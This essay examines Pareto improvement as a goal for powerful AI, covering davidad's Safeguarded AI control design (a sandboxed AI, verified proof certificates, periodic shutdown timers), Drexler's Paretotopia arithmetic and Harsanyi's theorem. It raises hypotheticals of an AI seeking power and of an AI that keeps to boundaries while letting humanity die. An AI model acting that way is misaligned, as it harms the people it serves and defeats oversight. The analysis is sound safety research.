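# Pareto improvement as a minimal goal for powerful AI

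## What a Pareto requirement is and why it is proposed for powerful AI

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. The term comes from welfare economics, which studies how to judge whether one state of society is better than another, and is named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). The idea is attractive because, if no one loses, no one has to decide whether the winners' gains justify the losers' losses.

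Some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea of a Pareto improvement to AI systems powerful enough to reshape society. In his 2018 conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler urged people to plan for futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, argues that plans for using very powerful AI should come close to being Pareto improvements for all citizens. The idea could also be made a rule for the AI itself. Under such a Pareto requirement, an AI may bring about only changes that leave everyone at least as well off as in a stated baseline, meaning the situation used for comparison.

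### Improvement and efficiency

Let uᵢ(y) be how well person i fares in outcome y. A proposed outcome y is a Pareto improvement on the baseline x if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one person j. This is the usual, weak form. The strong form requires everyone to gain, so uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every i. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement on it.

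Suppose a society has only two members, Maya and Tom, and only six outcomes are feasible. Higher numbers mean a better life, and zero means a life of constant misery.

| Outcome | Maya | Tom | Pareto improvement on the baseline? | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | – | No |
| A | 5 | 3 | Yes, weak | No |
| B | 5 | 6 | Yes, strong | Yes |
| C | 6 | 4 | Yes, strong | Yes |
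| D | 12 | 2 | No | Yes |
| E | 13 | 0 | No | Yes |

Outcome E is terrible because Tom lives in misery, but it is efficient because every alternative would make Maya worse off. "Efficient" here means only that no Pareto improvement is possible. Outcome A improves on the baseline but is not efficient, because moving from A to B would help Tom without hurting Maya. Outcomes B and C both improve on the baseline, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. The Pareto relation is a partial order, meaning that it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked.

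The last two columns of the table depend only on the order of each person's numbers. Multiplying all of Tom's numbers by a hundred, or replacing them with any others in the same order, would leave those columns unchanged, because the Pareto test compares each person's outcomes only with that same person's baseline. Favouring D over the baseline because Maya gains nine and Tom loses only one requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. That judgment assumes that Maya's units and Tom's are the same size (after the multiplication, Tom loses a hundred). The argument for D also requires aggregation, which combines several people's interests into one ranking so that a gain to Maya can outweigh a loss to Tom. The Pareto test requires neither, but it rules out D however large Maya's gain becomes.

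### Between a theory of value and a rule about boundaries

Why would anyone want so restrictive a test for a powerful machine? Mostly because the obvious alternatives look worse.

One alternative is to write down what is good, or what people value, and have the AI pursue it. davidad puts the difficulty of doing so first among the problems in his list: value is fragile and hard to specify. He would leave for later what he calls CEV-style alignment, which he considers harder than preventing extinction. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer.)

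People would disagree even with a well-written theory. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a 2026 exchange, davidad and Gabriel Alfour disagreed about abortion, though they like each other and both worry about AI risk. For davidad, the first few weeks of pregnancy carried almost no moral weight, and the period after viability carried extremely severe weight. Alfour answered that many people do give weight to the early weeks, and that viability is a poor dividing line because most babies would not survive without their parents either.

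By then davidad had changed his mind about how hard the specification problem is. He now thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models largely grasped what it means to be good, which makes alignment much easier than he had believed. Alfour denies that humans or models have found such a concept, and observes that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. If davidad is right, the goal would be easier to specify, but this would help less with the dispute, because a model's grasp of the good does not by itself give the people who live under its decisions a reason to accept them. Alfour would presumably still disagree about viability.

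The other alternative is to ask for very little. *Safety First*, an essay on davidad's earlier plans, argues that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes not occur, which is hopefully easier to secure than full alignment. A popular way to define "actively harmful" uses boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces the researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Boundaries are described mathematically with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the influence between an inside and an outside, so that someone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. An AI that respects boundaries does not cross them without consent.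 In early 2023 davidad's favourite target for an AI was to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which he found "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values.

An AI that only has to respect boundaries need not help anyone. If a stranger is drowning in a pond and a drone under the AI's control hovers nearby with a lifebelt, the AI can leave the drone idle without crossing anyone's boundary. An AI that also had orders to defend boundaries against outside threats would do better here, since water entering the lungs is arguably a crossing. But it would not help with harms that arise inside the body. The compilation excerpts an explanation of davidad's plan that quotes him as conceding that the plan probably could not be used to keep people from dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket. The plan could address violence and pandemics, which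 come from outside.

A comment under the same compilation describes a worse case, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until humanity can no longer run its own civilisation, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive. Everyone dies, although the AI has respected every boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. That may resolve the case of the automated economy if the AI made such a promise, but it doesn't help the stranger in the pond, who was promised nothing.

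Boundary rules can also forbid too much. In an exchange with the blogger Chipmonk, davidad gave the example of a patient who consents to surgery for a tumour, where an overzealous protector of boundaries would block the operation. He hopes for "boundary protocols" that handle consent, but did not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. He wants to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. These are mainly prohibitions, and Chipmonk suggested in the same exchange that clean water and clean air would need their own specifications. The 2023 list adds a handful of constructive tasks, with clean water as the example. So under a boundary rule, somebody has to choose and list the positive good that an AI does.

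A Pareto requirement looks like a middle course. Curing a cancer, rescuing a stranger and cleaning polluted water all meet it, because in each case someone gains and nobody loses. The requirement includes neither a ranking of lives nor a complete account of the good.

### Filter, goal and approximation

Whether it really covers those cases depends on how one reads it.

If the requirement is read as a filter, it only forbids. Let b be the baseline. An outcome y is permitted if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(b) for every person i. The baseline itself meets this condition, so if the baseline is what would happen without the AI, doing nothing is always permitted. The drone can hover over the pond without helping and still meet the requirement. The filter permits more than boundary rules do (it allows a treatment inside the skin if the patient gains), but it shares the defect it seemed to repair, which is that it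 never obliges the AI to help anyone.

The goal reading tells the AI to look for Pareto improvements and make them. The drone must now drop the lifebelt, so long as nobody loses by it. Only this reading gives the AI a positive objective, so anyone who recommends Pareto improvement as something for an AI to aim at needs it. But it doesn't specify how much the AI must do. An AI that hands one person a coin and then stops has made a Pareto improvement. The natural fix is to tell the AI to continue until no improvements remain, which means until the outcome is efficient. In the table, that still leaves the AI at either B or C, with no instruction for choosing between them. Finding every improvement available to several billion people is also a very open-ended goal, and davidad lists among his core problems the tendency of systems with goals to seek power as a means to them. A filter doesn't create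 this pressure, because the AI can satisfy it by doing nothing.

On the approximate reading, the AI should come as close to a Pareto improvement as it can. Suppose a city's tap water makes people ill, and an AI can make it safe for everyone at no charge. One resident earns a living by selling clean water from a truck. The exact filter forbids the whole project unless the truck owner is compensated for the lost trade. When a project affects millions of people, someone will nearly always be in the truck owner's position. The approximate reading allows the project, but it needs a way to measure closeness, for instance to decide whether one large loss is further from a Pareto improvement than ten small ones. Economists have long studied how to treat the people who lose from a change.

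### Drexler's futures and davidad's thirteenth point

Drexler and davidad both take the approximate reading, and neither of them, on inspection, is writing a rule for an AI to follow.

In a 2018 talk titled "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, spoke of futures "strongly approximately preferred by more or less everyone". Drexler's 2024 essay of the same title defines Paretotopian outcomes as accessible futures that a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer, in which almost everyone is better off than in the current state and almost no one is worse off. The reason for expecting such futures is that AI could multiply the resources available, so people would have much less to gain by fighting over shares.

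Drexler wants to align the goals of people, governments and armies. The 2018 talk is largely about laying political groundwork, by widening the range of futures that serious people will discuss and drafting agreements through informal diplomacy, so that coherent policies are ready when AI makes business as usual untenable. Drexler wants policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept and that would also make the rural poor well off. He expects advanced AI to come as a wide range of services, each performing tasks with bounded time and resources, and the talk does not describe a single AI that could be given the goal of Pareto improvement.

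The wording in davidad's 2023 list is closer to a requirement. In the thirteenth and last point, davidad places an ethical obligation on "us" to propose pivotal processes "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A pivotal process is a course of action, using very capable AI, that would end the period of acute danger from AI. The duty is to *propose* such a process, not to carry one out unasked. With "as close as possible", davidad concedes that an exact Pareto improvement may be out of reach. "Fair" adds a condition that the economists' definition lacks. B and C in the table are both Pareto improvements on the baseline, but C gives Maya three and Tom one.

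He also sets two tests of gain. People should be better off by their own lights and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective". He does not define the second phrase, but it probably means a standard of how well a life is going that does not depend on whose life it is or on that person's opinions. The two tests can give different results. A blood transfusion may improve the health of a patient whose faith forbids it, yet leave her worse off by her own lights. Requiring both tests protects people from an AI that overrides their judgment for their own good and from one that gives them what they ask for even when it harms them, but fewer changes qualify.

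For why the obligation holds, davidad cites "moral philosophy?" (the question mark is his). He then gives a more instrumental reason, which is close to Drexler's. The stakeholders, including engineers and governments, need to feel good about what they are working on and be able to cooperate without hiding their goals. To turn the point into a procedure, he suggests a bargaining rule from game theory.

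### The plan around point 13, and its fate

The list summarises a larger proposal, first called Open Agency Architecture and later Safeguarded AI. In outline, a very capable AI stays inside a secure computing environment. People, with help from weaker AI systems, write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of what must and must not happen in it. The capable AI searches for a plan and must supply a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that in the model the plan meets the specification with at least a stated probability. A small, formally verified checker examines the certificate, and a plan leaves the secure environment only if its certificate passes. A timer shuts the system down periodically so that people can change course.

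The specification is deliberately minimal, consisting of the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps a few bounded tasks, and respect for the natural boundaries of humans. To remove the incentive to gain power just to become more certain of success, davidad caps the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98 per cent. He also penalises plans that make the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. He says this can work even if the AI systems never value humans as ends in themselves.

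Point 13 sets the Pareto goal for the people who decide what to ask of the AI, not for the AI itself. This fits with an earlier point that governments must negotiate the objectives of a pivotal process internationally. The AI's design is even in some tension with the goal, because a penalty on divergence from the status quo applies to improvements as well as harms. An AI under that penalty would have no reason to look for improvements beyond its assigned tasks. In davidad's scheme, the large benefits come later, once the thin specification has given humanity more time.

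The plan became a funded programme in 2024 at ARIA, a British public agency for ambitious research. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software and models, starting with cybersecurity, and it ends in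 late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the budget at £59 million, lists eight new cybersecurity projects, and names Ammann as director and davidad as technical advisor.

Traces of point 13 remain. ARIA's earlier description of the programme invited work on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences among stakeholders, and Ammann's list of open problems still includes bargaining solutions for deciding which risks are acceptable. One example of a specification in her thesis is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This is a looser filter than the Pareto requirement, because it limits the chance of harm without checking that each person ends up no worse off. Nobody at the programme is building an AI that searches for Pareto improvements across a society.

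The idea has outlasted the plan. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay by Ammann, calls for coalitions of humans and AI systems that can efficiently reach Pareto-improving agreements. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), davidad says that "the Good involves Pareto-improving flourishing", mentions Paretotopia, and calls optimising for single-dimensional measures of the world "essentially, the root of all evil". His argument is now metaphysical. He thinks ethics is what a vast coalition of minds in different possible worlds would converge on, and since these minds cannot coerce one another, the coalition has to offer each of them a gain. One commenter called the theory a promissory note, which seems fair. Davidad also says he no longer sees much hope in international governance. In 2023 the Pareto standard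 was something for governments and engineers to negotiate towards, but by 2026 he was relying much more on AI systems to reach it themselves.

### The argument

One can assess the case for a Pareto requirement without settling whether davidad's metaphysics or any particular programme succeeds. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Everyone can accept a change that leaves them at least as well off as in the baseline.
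2. An AI, or the people directing it, can identify such changes without weighing one person's interests against another's.
3. Enough such changes exist, and lie within a powerful AI's reach, to be worth having.
4. Therefore a powerful AI can do a great deal of good, in a way that everyone can accept, without anyone having to decide whose interests outweigh whose.

The premises must all be true under the same meaning of "worse off", which is harder than making each true separately. If the water truck owner's loss of trade counts as being worse off, the clean-water project is not a Pareto improvement. Many other useful projects fail for the same reason, which makes premise 3 harder to defend. If the loss does not count, the project qualifies, but the owner has an obvious reason to refuse it, which puts premise 1 in doubt. Most people would probably say instead that the loss is real but small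 compared with the health of a city. That response weighs the owner against the city, which premise 2 was supposed to make unnecessary.

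## The argument from abundance: Drexler's Paretotopia

In a city a thousand times richer, the owner of the water truck could receive a fortune for the lost trade and hardly anyone would notice the cost. Drexler's case for Paretotopia is a general form of this thought. It supports the third premise, that enough mutual improvements lie within a powerful AI's reach to be worth having. Drexler first made the case in the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and set it out more carefully in the 2024 essay of the same name:

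1. AI may multiply the resources available to humanity by something like a thousand.
2. Extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.
3. An attempt to take nearly everything risks a conflict that could destroy the gains.
4. So each party does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

The parties he has in mind are mostly states, companies and other large actors.

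### Would resources grow a thousandfold?

Drexler puts ordinary growth of the world economy at around 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes 200 years, too long to influence anyone negotiating today. He thinks AI could make it happen soon enough to affect present decisions, because AI systems will be able to do almost any human task, including the research that produces better AI. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, describe a physical counterpart, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast interview from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses an estimate that such an economy would double about once a year if labour were free. At that rate a thousandfold increase would take about ten years.

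According to *AI industrial takeoff*, a series on the physical limits to growth, most economists expect far less, a few percentage points of growth at best, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies. Drexler's forecasting record isn't a strong reason to side with him. A commenter under *How and why to read Drexler on AI* points to an evaluation of seven futurists' thirty-year predictions from 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected a substantial part of the economy to lie outside the solar system by 2026.

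The argument doesn't need the full thousand, though, as some arithmetic shows.

### Two actors with half a unit each

Suppose two countries, A and B, start with half a unit of resources each. If the total grows to 1.5 units, an equal split gives each of them 0.75. If A takes 90 per cent instead, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B had before. If the total grows to 1,000 units and A again takes 90 per cent, B has 100 units, 200 times what it started with. To be no worse off than at the start, B needs a third of the total when it is 1.5 units, but only one part in two thousand when it is 1,000.

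Nearly every division of the larger total is therefore a Pareto improvement in resources, which we can see without weighing A against B. Even greedy divisions qualify. If A took 99.9 per cent, B would still have twice what it started with. Something other than the Pareto test has to restrain A, and Drexler looks for it in A's own interests.

He measures those interests on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of resources is worth the same, so a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He argues that when the total is very large, the difference between having 50 per cent of it and having 90 per cent becomes relatively small.

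This is true only in the sense that growth raises what A puts at risk to win the larger share. Growth doesn't shrink the prize itself. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8, which is worth about 0.85 of a doubling (log₂(1.8)) whether the total is 1.5 units or 1,000. If the total grows to 1.5 times its original size, an equal split is worth 0.58 of a doubling to A, which is less than the extra prize. If it grows to 1,000 times, an equal split is worth almost ten doublings.

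To see what this does to the decision, suppose that a failed grab leaves A back where it started, with half a unit, and that A can have an equal share for certain if it doesn't grab. Let Q be the new total and p the chance that the grab fails. An equal share is Q times A's starting amount, and 90 per cent is 1.8Q times that amount, so grabbing pays only when

(1 − p) × log₂(1.8Q) > log₂(Q).

At 1.5 times the total, A gains on average by grabbing if the chance of failure is below about 59 per cent. That threshold falls to 20 per cent at ten times the total, 11 per cent at a hundred times and 8 per cent at 1,000 times, so the intermediate cases also give Drexler some support. A war that left A with less than its original half unit would lower all of these thresholds.

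The argument depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. The table shows the chance of failure below which grabbing is worth the risk, under three assumptions about how value grows with resources. In the last row, x units are worth 1 − 0.5/x, so value starts at zero and levels off towards one.

| How value grows with resources | Total 1.5 times the start | Total 1,000 times the start |
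|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 71% | 44% |
| Logarithmically | 59% | 8% |
| Towards a ceiling | 47% | 0.04% |

These calculations compare A's prospects only with each other, so they involve no interpersonal comparison. They do require more information than the Pareto test, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

### One large step, seen from today

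Drexler recognizes that a logarithmic scale doesn't quite capture how little people would care about further gains at very high incomes. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who lives on $100,000 a year. On a logarithmic scale, this person should care as much about the difference between $100 million and $200 million as about doubling their current income, but he thinks most people plainly would not, since either of the larger sums would transform their life. This is close to the last row of the table, where there is almost nothing left to gain by grabbing more.

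Drexler concludes that the value people place on an outcome depends on their circumstances when they consider it, and that his argument requires a single decision about a very large expansion rather than a series of small ones. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later retrospective on two years of essays, repeats this condition and says that, under logarithmic utility, the value of a greater share diminishes while the shared interest in achieving the gains grows. If utility is strictly logarithmic, however, growth increases the shared interest without reducing the value of a greater share.

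The 8 per cent figure depends on a demanding condition: the government must believe that a failed grab would forfeit the whole expansion. Some governments may believe this, particularly if they expect a grab to start a war between nuclear powers. But even very fast growth happens year by year, and a government may be willing to risk losing one year of it. Suppose the economy doubles every year and A considers each year whether to make a grab. Success is still worth 0.85 of a doubling. If failure loses A only that year's growth, which is one doubling, a grab is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 46 per cent.

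Timing also matters in *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. If people bargained now, many might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, what they still want may be much harder to satisfy. So an agreement could be easier to reach before the expansion than after it. The parties would then have to keep the agreement once they were rich. Someone who made it while earning $100,000 a year, and thought a second hundred million hardly worth having, may by then want it a good deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which, if true, would help hold the parties to the agreement.

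### Values that keep growing

Some people value twice the resources twice as much, however rich they already are. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's happiness, is the usual moral example. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?* explains that such a view sets no upper limit on value, because enough happy people can produce any quantity of it. If each happy life takes about the same resources to create, value is linear in resources and the 44 per cent threshold applies.

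Linear values need not be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or who might collect galaxies as others collect coins. Drexler treats the satiation of desires as support for his argument, since people who have had enough have less reason to fight. But once abundance has satisfied the desires that can be satisfied, people spend their remaining wealth on whatever they cannot get enough of. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most cosmic resources to go to such preferences, if anyone deliberately decides how to use them. The growth that is supposed to reduce greed would then also increase the influence of the values it does least to moderate.

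Some linear views imply that we should prefer a gamble, not merely tolerate one. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one. Someone who holds it should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to many futures that most people would call wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. They admit that this view isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that the rival view, on which a great future is easy to reach, is probably wrong. MacAskill still calls Drexler's argument powerful in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where he summarises it as a claim about "most people", for whom getting some share matters much more than getting a larger one. For Drexler's purposes, the important question is whether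 this is also true of the people in a position to grab a larger share.

The best reply on Drexler's behalf is that people with different values can trade. Suppose most of humanity wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants, though the minority gets far more space. *Gains from trade through compromise*, an older paper on the same idea, describes two value systems that conflict on one question and agree on another. The side that cares more about the point of agreement concedes on the point of conflict, and both sides do better by their own standards.

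Trade works less well between two groups whose values are both linear. If one wants to fill the galaxies with temples to one god and the other with temples to a different god, more galaxies give them more to fight over. They could gain from a compromise only if some single use of resources served both, and they may not find one. A group that doesn't care about animals could also threaten to mistreat many of them unless a group that does care hands over resources. Those who care would then be worse off than if the group making the threat had never existed, whether or not they gave in. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel much of the value of the future, and they have no answer they are confident in.

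### Status and power

Growth also cannot raise everyone's rank. If B wants to be as rich as A, B loses when A takes 90 per cent, however large the total. Drexler replies that vast absolute gains can reduce this problem to some degree. In the 2018 talk, he imagines poverty disappearing while the ranking by wealth stays the same, so that the billionaires build starships and the poorest people have "only" orbital spacecraft.

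This reply has some force. If B gets 10 per cent of 1,000 units, its holdings double 7.6 times, while its share of the total halves 2.3 times. B would be worse off on balance only if it cared more than three times as much about doubling its share as about doubling its holdings. Some people may care that much, and anyone who can't bear others' gains is a harder case for any Pareto requirement, but ordinary concern for status doesn't outweigh a gain this large.

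Power over other people is a harder case, and Drexler calls the value placed on it "problematic" in the 2024 essay. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a partial answer in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They argue that the value of power also diminishes for typical individuals, most of whom would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. Typical people would therefore favour spreading power widely if they were behind a veil of ignorance about who will build advanced AI.

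I doubt that this would reassure B, since the typical individual isn't the one in charge of A. 

The argument from abundance is less reassuring where a few people already hold power. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public, which would let it keep more of the national output for itself.

### Security

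The calculations so far assume that A is choosing between a risky grab and a safe equal share. In practice, A may not think the share is safe, because B might be planning its own grab. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers. If A thinks a peaceful agreement has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing and leaving A where it started, the logarithmic threshold at 1,000 times the total rises from 8 to 26 per cent.

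Drexler has since taken up this problem directly. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he gives two great powers a choice between cooperating on defence and seeking domination, with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95 each | A −100, B +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A +100, B −100 | +100 or −100 each, uncertain |

The small gap between 95 and 100 illustrates the argument from abundance, that winning everything is barely better than sharing. Drexler says that states would cooperate, given mutual confidence and informed, rational choice, but the payoffs alone don't imply this. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A is sure to lose by cooperating but has some chance of winning by seeking domination too. Either way, A does better by seeking domination, and the same is true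 for B. The small gain from 95 to 100 is enough to make this a prisoner's dilemma.

Effective defences would change A's incentives. Suppose B cooperates but can still defeat an attempt at domination, and that a defeated A loses 100. If B's defences succeed more than one time in forty, A does better to cooperate as well. The threshold is this low because A gains only slightly more from domination than from cooperation. Drexler concedes in a footnote that his figures may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred national soil. If victory were worth 150 to A, B's defences would have to succeed more than 22 per cent of the time to make cooperation A's better choice.

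He expects advanced AI to make such defences possible through rapid construction of defensive systems and through what he calls structured transparency, meaning negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts about each side's forces while protecting other secrets. A power that sees the opportunity first could press its rival to accept it, mainly by warning of the dangers of an uncontrolled arms race. Nobody has built defences on this scale, and Drexler's confidence in them rests on a very general belief about what well-positioned AI could do. He does treat this premise as separate from abundance, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

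### People outside the bargain

Drexler's argument gives A a reason to be fair to people who could resist, but much less reason to be fair to those who couldn't. Bostrom and colleagues consider a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agrees to it, so they argue that fairness requires her to receive a commensurate share of the benefits. They call this desideratum universal benefit, and it covers everyone alive at the transition.

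Abundance makes the benefit cheap to provide. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5 per cent of it would be enough to give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other goods. If it grew a thousandfold, the income alone would take less than half of one per cent. At that level of wealth, it might not matter much whether a state gave away 0.1 per cent of its output or 10 per cent, so long as it gave something. They call the guarantee of such small but sufficient generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity.

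Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires now give around $50 billion a year to philanthropy, about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. But they choose the causes, so their giving does not guarantee anything for a particular child in Azerbaijan. Universal benefit is also a weaker requirement than Pareto improvement. The girl might receive her share and still lose something worth more to her, or the gamble might fail and leave nobody to compensate.

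Bostrom and colleagues also say that fast technological change could reshuffle people's positions, as some skills and businesses become worthless and others make their owners rich. They don't predict this, but they think an extreme reshuffle is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times. In the last footnote of the 2024 essay, Drexler writes that deep disruption seems inevitable in every scenario of great technological capability, so he sees no practical point in asking whether people would be right to prefer any such future, all things considered, to the world they already know. That is reasonable advice for a government choosing among the futures open to it, but it sets aside the comparison with the present that he uses to define a Paretotopian outcome.

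A translator's income might rise two-hundredfold in the same year that her profession disappears. She would have more resources, and Drexler's argument gives good grounds for thinking that a world with powerful AI could make nearly everyone this much richer. But an AI under a Pareto requirement would still have to find out whether she was better off, and it couldn't learn that from her bank balance.

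## Choosing among improvements without weighing people

Suppose the AI could find out whether a proposed outcome would leave each person, including the translator, at least as well off as the baseline. It could then apply the Pareto test by interviewing people one at a time, and it wouldn't matter if Maya exaggerated her gain and Tom understated his.

That takes care of finding improvements. But a powerful AI will probably find a great many, and it can't carry out all of them. Set Maya's and Tom's baseline positions at zero, so that the numbers now measure gains, and give the AI three options:

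- X gives Maya 10 and Tom 1.
- Y gives Maya 1 and Tom 10.
- Z gives each of them 4.

Each option is a Pareto improvement on the baseline, but none is a Pareto improvement on either of the others. The Pareto relation is a partial order, and it leaves X, Y and Z unranked rather than ranking them equal. If X and Y were tied, raising Maya's gain in X from 10 to 11 would make X better than Y. But the Pareto relation doesn't rank even the improved X above Y, because Tom still prefers Y. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) includes Pareto orderings among the standard cases of incomplete preference and makes a similar point about one person, Ann, who can rank neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) above the other without being indifferent between them.

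An AI that favoured Maya, or whose owner did, could therefore pick X every time without breaking the rule.

### Whichever comes first

If the AI makes the first improvement it finds and then looks for another, the result depends on the order of discovery, which may have nothing to do with anyone's claims. Suppose it finds X first. Maya would then lose six units in a move to Z and nine in a move to Y, so neither counts as an improvement and Tom stays at 1. If the AI had found Y first, Maya would have been left at 1 instead. An AI that starts work where it already has good data will tend to find improvements there first, and some of them will use up land or computing power that other people's improvements needed.

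This happens because the AI compares each step with the situation it has just created. If it always compares with (0, 0) instead, all three options stay open, but it is also allowed to give Maya 10, take 9 away by switching to Y, and then switch back.

### Three rules

The AI could instead compare all the options at once and apply a rule for choosing. Three common rules are to add up the gains, to multiply them (the Nash product), and to look only at whoever does worst. The last column shows what each rule chooses if someone multiplies Tom's numbers by ten.

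| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice | Choice with Tom's scale × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 8 | X or Y | Y |
| Nash product | 10 | 10 | 16 | Z | Z |
| Worst-off | 1 | 1 | 4 | Z | X |

Rescaling Tom's numbers changes nothing about Tom, so a rule whose choice changes in the last column must rely on some further fact about how his scale relates to Maya's. The sum requires comparable units, while the worst-off rule requires comparable levels, because it depends on Tom at 1 being worse off than Maya at 10. On the new scale X gives them 10 each, so the worst-off rule, which looked most protective of Tom, now chooses X, the option he likes least.

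The Nash product passes this test, since multiplying Tom's scale by ten multiplies all three products by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But the AI could also toss a coin between X and Y. If the numbers reflect how Maya and Tom feel about gambles, the toss is worth 5.5 to each of them in expectation, so both prefer it to Z. That makes the toss a Pareto improvement on Z, the apparent compromise, when judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the coin lands. It is not a Pareto improvement ex post, when judged by the result, because one of them always ends up with 1 when Z would have given them 4.

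Nearly everything a powerful AI might do has uncertain results, so gambles like this are the normal case.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about exactly this situation. It concerns lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
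2. The social ranking, here the one the AI chooses by, also follows expected utility theory.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is indifferent too. This is Pareto indifference.

The conclusion is that social utility S is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

S = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + c.

Here c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If we also assume that a lottery ranks higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one, we can take every weight to be positive.

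The idea of the proof is easy to see with Maya and Tom. By the third assumption, S can depend only on their two utilities. Now imagine an outcome V that gives each of them 5.5 for certain. Neither cares whether they get V or the coin toss between X and Y, so S must give V and the toss the same value. By the second assumption, the value of the toss is the average of the values of X and Y. Hence

S(5.5, 5.5) = ½S(10, 1) + ½S(1, 10).

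The same reasoning works for any two outcomes and any odds, so S of a weighted average is always the same weighted average of the S values. The graph of S is therefore a flat plane, which means S = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + c.

Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later authors gave various replacements. The paper adds another, which writes people's utilities as the rows of a matrix and shows that the planner's utilities must be a linear combination of those rows.

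The Nash product is nonlinear. It gives V a value of 30.25 but X and Y only 10 each, so a toss between X and Y has an average value of 10. An AI that ranked outcomes by the product and gambles by their average product would give something up to get V instead of the toss, although neither of the people it is supposed to serve cares which they get.

This is awkward for the second premise of the argument for a Pareto requirement, which says that an AI can identify acceptable changes without weighing one person's interests against another's. The AI can do that, but if it also chooses among those changes consistently under risk and respects unanimous indifference, its choices imply a set of weights, even if nobody specified them.

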